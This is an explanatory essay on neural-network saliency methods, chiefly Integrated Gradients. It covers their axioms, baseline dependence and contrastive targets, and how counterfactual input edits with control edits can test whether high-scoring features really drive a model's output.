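# Testing saliency with counterfactual edits: do the input features a neural network scores as important drive its output?

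## What a saliency score says and what an edit tests

A saliency method scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it matters to the network's output. The scores form a heat map over a photograph, or a row of numbers, one per word, for a sentence. Developers use them to debug models and look for bias, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. A counterfactual edit changes one part of the input and keeps the rest fixed; running the network again then shows whether the output changes. Both methods seem to show which parts of the input drive the output, so people can use edits to check saliency scores. Whether that check is fair depends on what "drive" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

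### The model as a function

Here, a neural network is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and returns one number, $f(x)$. A feature is whatever unit the analyst wants to score and edit, such as a word, a pixel, or a region of an image.

Real networks return many numbers, so the analyst has to pick one to explain, called the target output. An image classifier computes a raw score for every class, then converts these scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. A language model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word) from thousands of candidates, which are too many to explain at once. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution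 Methods*, therefore explain why the model favoured the label it chose over the runner-up. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language models, compares whole responses, scoring each token by its contribution to the model's preference for a desirable response over an undesirable one. A word can matter a great deal to one of these comparisons and not at all to another, so a saliency score means little unless the target output is stated.

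The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of slopes $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each slope is the rate at which the target output changes when feature $i$ alone changes by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the network computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues built their saliency maps from these slopes. They reasoned from a linear model, where a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, with the gradient as the weights. Each pixel in their maps shows the largest absolute slope across its colour channels, so a small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

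Gradient saliency needs an extra step for text. A language model converts each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, so the gradient for a token is also a vector, and the analyst has to reduce it to one score, for instance by taking the vector's length. A tiny change to an embedding usually doesn't produce the embedding of any word, so the gradient describes changes that no writer could make.

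### Edits, controls and flips

Write $x_{i \leftarrow v}$ for the input $x$ with the value $v$ in place of feature $i$. The edit effect is

$$f(x) - f(x_{i \leftarrow v}),$$

which is positive when the edit lowers the target output. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, gives a simple case. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a saliency method gives "France" a high score. The notes tell students not to stop there: change "France" to "Italy" and verify that the output becomes "Rome".

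When an edit changes the model's answer, as it does there, the change is called a flip. Flips and large effects often occur together, but either can occur without the other. In a two-way classification, an edit that lowers the winning class's probability from 95% to 60% has a large effect but doesn't flip the answer. An edit that lowers it from 51% to 49% does flip the answer, though its effect is very small.

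The effect of an edit should also be compared with that of a control edit, which makes the same kind of change to the same number of features at low-scoring or random places. Almost any damage to a sentence may change the output a little. Some edits also produce off-distribution inputs, unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to that unfamiliarity rather than to the loss of important features. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh include a random ranking of tokens among the methods they compare. A saliency method that cannot beat this ranking has not located the features that drive the output.

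Edits can also test saliency scores inside a network. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) starts with small modifications to a language model's internal state, one at each token position, and uses Integrated Gradients to score how much each contributes to a change in behaviour. It then removes one modification at a time, reruns the later layers and plots the measured effect against the score.

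### Three meanings of "drives"

Someone who asks whether a feature drives the output may want to know whether a tiny change to that feature would change the output, which can be answered from the gradient.

The question may instead be whether replacing the feature would change the output. Making the edit answers this, but only for the replacement the analyst used. *FlyHack* (2026) stress-tests claims about a visual model wired after a connectome (a map of a nervous system's connections). It replaces the signal on a connection with zero, an average or a value from a counterfactual input, and treats these as distinct causal questions. It finds that saliency methods rank the important connections highly under any of these replacements, but that the size of a score is meaningful only for the replacement it is based on.

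We can also ask what share of the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at a baseline $x'$ belongs to feature $i$. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of contributions $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one per feature, to the prediction at $x$ relative to $x'$. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, computes these contributions by averaging gradients along a straight path from baseline to input. They add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. Unlike a slope or an edit effect, a share depends partly on convention, because when features interact, no single run of the model returns it and someone has to choose a rule for dividing the total.

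For a linear model, the differences hardly matter. For example, $f = 3a + 0b$ outputs 6 at the input $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and 0 at a baseline where $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (tiny change) | 3 | 0 |
| Edit effect of setting the feature to 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Share of the difference from the baseline | 6 | 0 |

All three measures attribute the output entirely to $a$. They can also be converted into one another. Multiplying the slope of 3 by the change of 2 gives the edit effect of 6, and the share is also 6, whatever the value of $b$.

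Even here, the slope differs from the other two quantities, because it is a rate and they are amounts. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a linear forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where the investor has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$. The second investment has the larger slope, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it there. But the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000, and the second for only \$10,000. Both rankings are correct, one by slope and the other by amount. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and amounts "global" ones, though elsewhere "global" usually means an explanation that covers a whole population of inputs. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*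 (2019) adopts the same distinction and advises against comparing explanations of one kind with those of the other.

In a nonlinear model, multiplying the slope by the size of the change no longer makes the saliency score match the effect of the edit. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a tiny change does nothing, but setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

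Edit effects can also differ from shares. Another example from Sundararajan and colleagues is $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an edit effect of 1. These effects sum to 2, although the output differs by only 1 between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients gives the whole 1 to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values, a game theory rule that adds features one at a time and averages over every order, give each feature one half. They concede that preferring one of these divisions to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

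Better engineering will not remove the conflict. Ancona and colleagues studied when the scores of a set of features, whatever its size, add up to the effect of removing the whole set. They proved that for Integrated Gradients, one-at-a-time removal and three related methods, this holds only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot also record the interactions between features. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves a related impossibility result by counting parameters. A saliency map over $D$ features holds $D$ numbers, but even a linear function has $D + 1$ parameters, its weights plus a constant, so no map can both describe the function near the input and account completely for the output.

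### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, and editing the "income" field changes the score. The edit shows that the number in that field is a cause of the model's output, but it doesn't show that income causes people to repay loans. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this distinction by separating the true features of a person or object from the values entered into the algorithm. The two are the same in ordinary use but can differ in a test, because the tester can enter any value.

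Their smallest example shows what goes wrong without the separation. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the model ignores $x_2$, and suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The average output is one half. Someone who observes only that $x_2 = 1$ can infer that $x_1 = 1$ and will expect an output of 1. A Shapley calculation that treats missing features this way, by conditioning on the known ones, gives $x_2$ a score of one quarter at the input $(1, 1)$. If we instead set $x_2$ to 1 while $x_1$ keeps its usual distribution, the average output stays at one half. Under that rule $x_2$ scores zero, as it should, because the model never uses it. However, the calculation then has to run the model on combinations such as $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, which never occur in the data.

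If we ask only about causes of the output, anyone who can run the model can test them exactly. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, explain in terms of causal inference that the trained model is itself the causal model, so nobody has to guess its equations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims into three levels. Associational claims are about whether A and B occur together, interventional claims are about whether changing A changes B, and counterfactual claims are about whether B would have been different in this particular case had A been different. Evidence at one level is not enough to support claims at the next. Doctors can't test a counterfactual directly, because they can't both give a drug to a patient and withhold it at the same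 moment. Testing one on a network takes two runs, provided any random sampling stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues are much more doubtful about counterfactual claims concerning a model's internal representations, where the researcher may not know which concept an intervention has altered. Some of that doubt also applies to inputs. Swapping "France" for "Italy" tests the effect of that swap, but showing that it tests the model's use of the concept of a country takes further argument.

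In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) class all gradient-based scores as associational, and causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. That is right for questions about the world, but for questions about the model, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a slope is a property of $f$ itself and gives the effect of a very small intervention.

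Other methods deliberately include the world's causal links in the explanation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for the fact that real changes in one feature often change another by splitting each feature's total effect into a direct and an indirect part. In $f = 3a + 0b$, suppose that in the world each extra unit of $b$ raises $a$ by 2. The direct effect of $b$ is still zero, but its total effect is 6 per unit. The total effect may be what matters to an applicant deciding whether to get more education. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) does something similar with gradients, using a path that depends on an assumed causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. By design, changing the graph changes the scores even when the model stays the same. Editing one input field and rerunning the model cannot confirm such scores, because their accuracy also depends on whether the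 graph is correct.

### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Edits can test sets of features as well as single ones. A set is necessary if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the output. Mothilal and Tan give a classifier that outputs yes when $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. When all three features are 1, the sum is 0.6 and the output is yes. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and flips the output, so $x_1$ is necessary. It is not sufficient, because alone it contributes only 0.4. Setting either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 0 leaves 0.5 and the output stays yes, but setting both to 0 flips it. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines both notions for sets of features, and measures the degree of each by how often it holds over a chosen range of inputs. A single saliency score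 does not distinguish a necessary feature from a sufficient one.

Everyone in this debate wants saliency maps to be faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could learn from the highlights when to trust the answer, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used. So neither human approval nor improved human performance is evidence of faithfulness. They worry that a judge may rely on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending.

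For heat maps, Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure as a stress test in which removing the high-scoring parts of the input should change the decision, while removing the low-scoring parts should not. They note that such tests assume different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. Even a function as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$ violates it. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail on some inputs, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of assigning a pass or fail. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust such tests because they could not tell whether a bad result was due to the saliency method, the model, or the strangeness of the altered input.

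Researchers have taken three positions in response to that difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that trust in a saliency method should rest on the mathematical properties it satisfies, and that Integrated Gradients, which satisfies them, can be read as an account of each feature's influence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use saliency to select features, then test the selection with natural-looking edits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) argues that anyone who wants to know how a model responds to changes should state the question precisely and query the model directly, without relying on saliency scores.

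## The case for reading Integrated Gradients as influence

Sundararajan and colleagues set out axioms that a saliency method should satisfy, and they argue that most methods break at least one. If a method satisfies them all, its scores need no counterfactual edit to confirm them. A feature's "influence" is then its share of the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline.

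### Where the plain gradient fails

The argument starts from the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, described earlier. Its gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, but changing $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1.

This problem, known as saturation, also affects real networks. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee gave the image classifier Inception V4 a series of pictures that brightened step by step from solid black to a full photograph. The output for the correct class rose early in the series and then flattened, so the gradient at the full photograph was small.

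Integrated Gradients (IG) collects slopes along the whole series instead of only at its end. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at that point, and the integral averages this slope over the line. The factor in front, $x_i - x_i'$, is the distance that feature $i$ travels, so multiplying by it turns the average slope into an amount of change in the output.

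In the example, let the baseline be 0, so the point on the path is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 in the first half of the path, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 in the second half, so it averages 0.5. The feature changes by 2 along the path, so its score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This equals the effect of setting $x$ to 0.

### The axioms

The match in that example is no accident. It follows from completeness, which here gives the whole difference from the baseline to the only feature, $x$. To derive completeness, follow the output along the path by writing $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$, so that $g(0)$ is the output at the baseline and $g(1)$ the output at the input. By the chain rule, $g$ changes at the rate

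$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus states that the integral of a rate of change is the total change, so

$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

The isolated corners of a ReLU, where the slope is undefined, don't affect the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when people use the output as a number, not just to pick a label. In their example, a model sets insurance premiums from credit features, and complete scores would account for the whole difference between a person's premium and the baseline premium.

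Completeness implies a weaker axiom called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature but produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this rule in the example above. A companion rule requires a score of zero for any feature that does not affect the function's output.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that return the same output for every input also receive the same scores, however their internals differ. IG complies because it uses only the gradients of $f$. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), do not. Both pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer, and both replace the derivatives with rules of their own. DeepLIFT, for instance, divides the change in a unit's output since the baseline by the change in its input. Sundararajan and colleagues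 show the consequence with two small networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks compute the same function. At the input $(3, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, both output 1, and IG assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both. DeepLIFT's basic rule, called Rescale, gives the same scores as IG on the first network but assigns 2 and −1 on the second. Any edit to the inputs has the same effect on both networks, so the difference in Rescale's scores can only come from how the networks are wired. Rescale is therefore not implementation-invariant, although Sarpong and Commey list it as such.

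Linearity requires that if a model's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Symmetry requires that two features receive equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

Symmetry singles out the straight line. Take $f = x_1 x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. Along the straight line, each feature gets one half. A path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ gives everything to $x_2$, because the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to move. Both divisions satisfy completeness, but only the first treats the two features equally. Sundararajan and colleagues borrow a theorem from economics, where the same mathematics divides the cost of a project among its participants. It shows that only methods that integrate gradients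 along paths satisfy all of completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the zero-score rule. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry.

The uniqueness claim is limited to methods that use a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths yields other methods that satisfy the same axioms, including Shapley values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to later counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They repair the argument by proving that, for each of four other sets of axioms, IG is the only method within a certain class that satisfies them. Sarpong and Commey take this agreement as support for IG, but add that each proof fixes the class of methods in advance. The axioms rule out many arbitrary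 scores, but someone who finds Shapley's division fairer can still reasonably use it.

### What the axioms are meant to replace

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted edit tests partly because altered inputs can be unlike the network's training data. They also considered checking scores against boxes people had drawn around objects, but a network may legitimately use the surroundings. In their image of a cabbage butterfly, for example, IG also highlights the leaf. They argue that axioms at least rule out a fault in the saliency method.

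That claim is too strong. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the blends of baseline and photograph on which IG runs the model don't belong to the training distribution either. In their Inception V4 example, the steep slopes come early in the path, so much of the final score reflects how the network responds to nearly black pictures. The axioms hold whatever the network does on such pictures, but they can't ensure that its behaviour there is relevant to how it handles photographs.

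Still, IG has uncovered real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers then inspected the architecture and confirmed the fault that the scores had suggested. The network did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so any two atoms of the same type with the same numbers and types of bonds contributed identically.

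A second finding rests on the scores alone. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, "charles" scored highly as a sign of a yes/no question in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" The researchers call this an undesirable correlation. A developer can use the score to choose which word to change, and could then test the correlation directly by swapping in another first name.

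### Computing IG on a language model

The embeddings of a prompt form a table of numbers, with one row per token. For the baseline, the analyst needs a second table of the same size. Sundararajan and colleagues use all zeros for text. No word has an all-zero embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so an all-zero vector represents a completely unimportant word. Bau Lab lists other options, including the embedding of a padding token, an average embedding and random text.

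The analyst then picks a number of steps $m$. At step $k$, the computer builds a table that lies a fraction $k/m$ of the way from the baseline to the real prompt. It runs the model on this table to get the target output and runs backwards to get the gradient for every entry. After the last step it averages the gradients, multiplies each average by the difference between the real entry and the baseline entry, and sums across each row. If $e$ is the real table and $e'$ the baseline, token $t$ scores

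$$s_t = \sum_{j} (e_{tj} - e'_{tj}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{tj}} .$$

Summing across a row preserves completeness and keeps the sign of the score, so a token can count for or against the output. Taking the row's norm instead, as analysts sometimes do with plain gradients, loses both.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of $f(x) - f(x')$, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was so far from linear. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so IG can take hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient. By completeness, the scores should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so a large gap between the two means that more steps are needed. In the ReLU example, where the right total is 1, ten steps give 0.8 and a hundred give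 0.98. A small gap shows that the sum is accurate, but not that the baseline is a good choice.

For text, the intermediate tables contain vectors that belong to no word. Bau Lab describes a 2024 variant, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, that follows a bent path closer to real word embeddings, and credits it with better results on sentiment and question-answering tasks. Any token the baseline leaves unchanged also scores exactly zero. In the baseline for their translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence, so those markers could not receive any credit, however the network used them.

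### Why this answer and not that one

The choice of target output matters as much as the choice of baseline. Someone debugging a language model usually wants to know why it wrote one token and not another. A contrastive target addresses this question by subtracting the alternative token's logit from the chosen token's logit. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 1 means that the chosen token is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative.

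Because IG is linear, the contrastive scores are the scores for one token minus the scores for the other. If the word "capital" in "The capital of France is" raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, it gets a high score for either city alone but a contrastive score of zero, so "France" stands out.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such targets to diagnose mistakes by small open models on standard benchmarks. They collected 926 failures in instruction following (IFEval), long tasks for agents (GAIA2), mathematics (MATH) and coding (EvalPlus). For each failure, four stronger language models proposed which token was the first wrong one, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a contrast token that would lead the model to a correct output if it replaced the wrong one. They found usable pairs for 41% of the MATH failures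 and for 17% to 21% of the others. The diagnoses therefore cover the minority of failures that changing a single token could correct.

One prompt was a request for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The target was the logit of the comma minus the logit of "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should lower this difference. The word had a clearly negative score in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in the small model, and the researchers concluded that the small model had given the instruction too little weight.

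They sorted the cases into three groups: those where a heat map over the input is enough to reveal the problem, those where the heat map gives no clue but a graph tracing scores from layer to layer does, and those where neither helps. Heat maps were enough for most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but a large fraction of the MATH failures stayed unexplained even with the graph. One of these was a wrong digit in the model's estimate of 1.0175 to the power of 20, which probably came from the calculation itself rather than from which words the model used. Across 57 cases from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, the heat map gave no clue in 23, or 40%. That share is rough, because the success rates reported elsewhere in the paper imply about 145 cases from those benchmarks.

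Among 20 IFEval failures they could explain, the researchers found too little weight on relevant tokens in 70%, too much on irrelevant ones in 5%, and both in 25%. These classifications rely on difficult human judgements about heat maps. Before discussing their definitions, the two annotators agreed on the outcome category in 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed in 88% of cases on EvalPlus, the only benchmark with a second agreement figure.

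The scores come from AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to the attention layers of language models, not from IG. AttnLRP needs only one backward pass to score the tokens, which helps because the GAIA2 prompts average 12,000 tokens. But it belongs to a family of methods that violate implementation invariance, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it relaxes the rule that the total score stays the same from layer to layer. So the axiomatic case for IG gives these diagnoses little support, and they need other evidence.

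Tan and colleagues supply some evidence by editing prompts. In 60 randomly chosen failures, they masked tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until the model stopped preferring the wrong token. With AttnLRP's ranking, this took 1.7 tokens on average and worked every time. With plain gradients, it took 3.7 tokens and worked in 97% of cases. They don't report masking random tokens as a control, so it's unclear how easily any damage to the prompt would have removed the error. The test also doesn't support their most common diagnosis, that the model neglected a token, because masking the highest-scoring tokens can show only that the model relied on them. For the missing commas, a better edit would be to delete the instruction and see whether the preference for a comma barely changes.

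They also applied larger Qwen3 models to the small model's IFEval mistakes and found that the total of the scores became more negative with model size. They take this as a sign that the larger models improve for genuine reasons. The total is weak evidence of that, because if the scores add up even roughly to the target, their total has to turn negative once a model prefers the right token for whatever reason. The breakdown by part of the prompt is more informative. The instruction's contribution was not negative in the smallest model but became clearly negative in the larger ones, as expected if the larger models are using the instruction.

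### The baseline objection

Every IG score depends on the baseline, and critics ask how a score can measure influence if it changes when the analyst changes the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and an analyst explains its predictions with a baseline of all zeros. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero, so blood sugar gets a score of zero, although that level would be fatal. The same thing happens in images. With a black baseline, IG cannot highlight the black parts of a killer whale, and with a baseline of any other solid colour, it cannot highlight parts of that colour.

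They try several alternatives, and each has its own problem:

- The valid image farthest from the input avoids the blindness, but it contains a great deal of information about the input and so does not represent absence.
- A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred.
- Random noise can match the input at some pixels by chance.
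- Averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data, a method called expected gradients, reduces the blindness, but with the same number of samples its scores come less close to completeness than IG's.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels. The blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them, so the ranking of baselines depended partly on the removal method. They did not name a best baseline.

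Sundararajan and colleagues defend the baseline by arguing that blaming an event on a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline makes that comparison explicit, so a feature that already has its "absent" value should get no credit. They recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and carries no signal of its own. A near-zero output is not enough by itself, because an attacker could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and use it as the baseline for a picture of an elephant. The feature scores would then partly reflect the altered microscope picture.

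Sarpong and Commey develop this defence into a general theory that saliency methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed for. A plain gradient, for example, describes how the output changes close to an input, so it fails when someone uses it to compare that input with a distant baseline. Their taxonomy covers methods that divide a single prediction among its features, and classifies them by five choices: what counts as a feature's absence, the reference input, the path, the distribution of any perturbations, and the rule for passing scores through the network.

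They illustrate baseline dependence with $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, each feature scores one half. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1, because only $x_2$ differs between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct because each explains the difference from its own baseline. They consider baseline dependence a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the scores as the only correct ones. Their ten-item reporting checklist therefore includes the baseline, the target output and the number of steps.

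This is a good answer to the charge that IG contradicts itself. In the blood sugar case, moving the value from 0 to 0 changes nothing, so a score of zero is correct. But users must still find a baseline that matches their question. Sarpong and Commey write that a zero baseline is "almost always wrong" for images. That judgement makes sense only if users have a particular comparison in mind that a black image doesn't provide. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. A doctor would more naturally ask why the network graded an eye as diseased rather than healthy, and comparing the photograph with a black image doesn't answer that.

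Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading a score as a forecast of what would happen if the feature increased by one unit. In the ReLU example, the score at $x = 2$ is 1, but raising $x$ to 3 does not change the output. Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, which gives the effect of replacing the entire input with the baseline. It does not determine how the output responds when only some features change, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on this.

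In one case, though, an IG score and an edit effect must agree. Suppose the baseline for "The capital of France is" is the prompt "The capital of Italy is" instead of a table of zeros, and each country's name is a single token. Every other token is the same in both prompts and scores zero. By completeness, "France" receives the whole difference in the target output, which is exactly the effect of swapping the two names. Running the model once on each prompt gives the same result with much less computation. IG becomes useful when the prompts differ in several words, because two runs show only the combined effect, while IG also divides it among the words. That division again depends on the straight path.

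## The case for letting edits judge what saliency finds

An IG score and an edit effect are guaranteed to agree only in special cases, such as swapping "France" for "Italy". Some researchers therefore treat a high score as a hypothesis that the model relies on a feature, and test it by editing that feature. If the two results conflict, they rely on the edit result.

Saliency is still useful on this view, because nobody can try every edit. A 50-word question contains more than two million different sets of five words, and each word has thousands of possible replacements. Scoring the words with IG usually takes no more than a few hundred passes through the model, and it gives the analyst a short list of words to edit first. The edits then decide whether those words drive the output, because they show how the output changes when the input really changes, and the result doesn't depend on a path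 or a set of axioms.

### The procedure

1. Fix the target output. For example, *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* examines reactions with two plausible products and explains the difference between the probabilities that a network gives to the correct product and the incorrect one.
2. Score every feature for that target output.
3. Choose the top-scoring features, with their number settled in advance.
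4. Write down the edit and the expected result before running the model. An analyst who skips this step can read almost any result as confirmation.
5. Prepare the control edits.
6. Run the model on every version. If the model samples its answers, run each version many times. A model that refuses the original request in 12 of 20 runs and the edited one in 9 of 20 may not have responded to the edit at all.
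7. Compare the effect of the main edit with the effects of the controls.

For the last step, let $S$ be the set of top-scoring features and $R$ a control set of the same size. Write $x_S$ and $x_R$ for the inputs with those features edited. The extra effect of editing the top-scoring features is

$$[f(x) - f(x_S)] - [f(x) - f(x_R)] = f(x_R) - f(x_S),$$

averaged over several choices of $R$. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90. Editing the top-scoring words lowers this to 0.30, and editing random words lowers it to 0.80 on average. The raw effect is 0.60, but any edit of that size costs about 0.10, so the choice of words accounts for 0.50.

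A different control helps when the claim is about the meaning of an edit. If researchers change the gender of a person in a prompt and the model's answers change, gender may not be the cause, because models can react to any rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends also measuring how much the answers vary under edits that shouldn't matter, such as a superficial rewording. If they vary about as much, the researchers can't attribute the change to gender.

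Each combination of score and result supports a different conclusion:

| Score | Output after the edit | What the analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High | Changes more than under control edits | The model relies on the feature for this input, at least when this replacement takes its place. |
| High | Changes no more than under control edits | The edit doesn't support the score. The score may be wrong, another feature may supply the same information, or the replacement may be too similar to the original. |
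| Low | Changes | The score missed something that affects the output, or the replacement had an influence of its own. |
| Low | Does not change | The difference between the original and this replacement doesn't matter to the output. Other replacements still might. |

A low saliency score doesn't guarantee that replacing a word will have a small effect. If the analyst replaces an unimportant word with "not", the output may change because of the new word, which the saliency method never scored.

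The analyst also has to separate whether the output changes as the score predicts from whether it should change, given the task. Suppose a feature has a low score and editing it leaves the output the same, as predicted, but a competent answer would have changed. The saliency method still passes the test, because the error is in the model's output.

### Questions about pictures, tables and passages

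Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, found many such failures. To their knowledge, nobody had used saliency scores so extensively to design edits. Two of them, Taly and Sundararajan, had distrusted edit tests when they helped invent IG a year earlier, but now they offered the results of their edits as "empirical validation" of IG's scores. The networks they studied are long out of date, so the work matters mainly for its method.

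One network answered questions about photographs by choosing among 3,000 common answers, and was right 61.1% of the time. The researchers used IG to score the words of each question, with the same photograph and an empty question as the baseline. They left out cases where the network gave the same answer to the empty question, because there was no change of answer to explain.

For the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the network correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", scored highly. The answer was still "very" when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and when they asked how soon the bricks were fading or how fast the bricks were speaking. The low scores had correctly predicted that replacing these words would not change the answer. The edits also showed that the network was wrongly ignoring words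 that matter to the question's meaning.

To see how far the problem extended, the researchers ranked words by how often they were among the top-scoring words in a question, then deleted all but the first few words of this ranking from every question. The network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with every word deleted and more than half with only "color" left, so most of the accuracy it kept in the second case came from the photographs rather than the word. The next words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", and the researchers suspect that the network used such words to determine what type of answer to give. The test shows that a few words are enough for much of the accuracy, but the researchers didn't repeat it with words ranked at random, so it doesn't show that IG found the best few.

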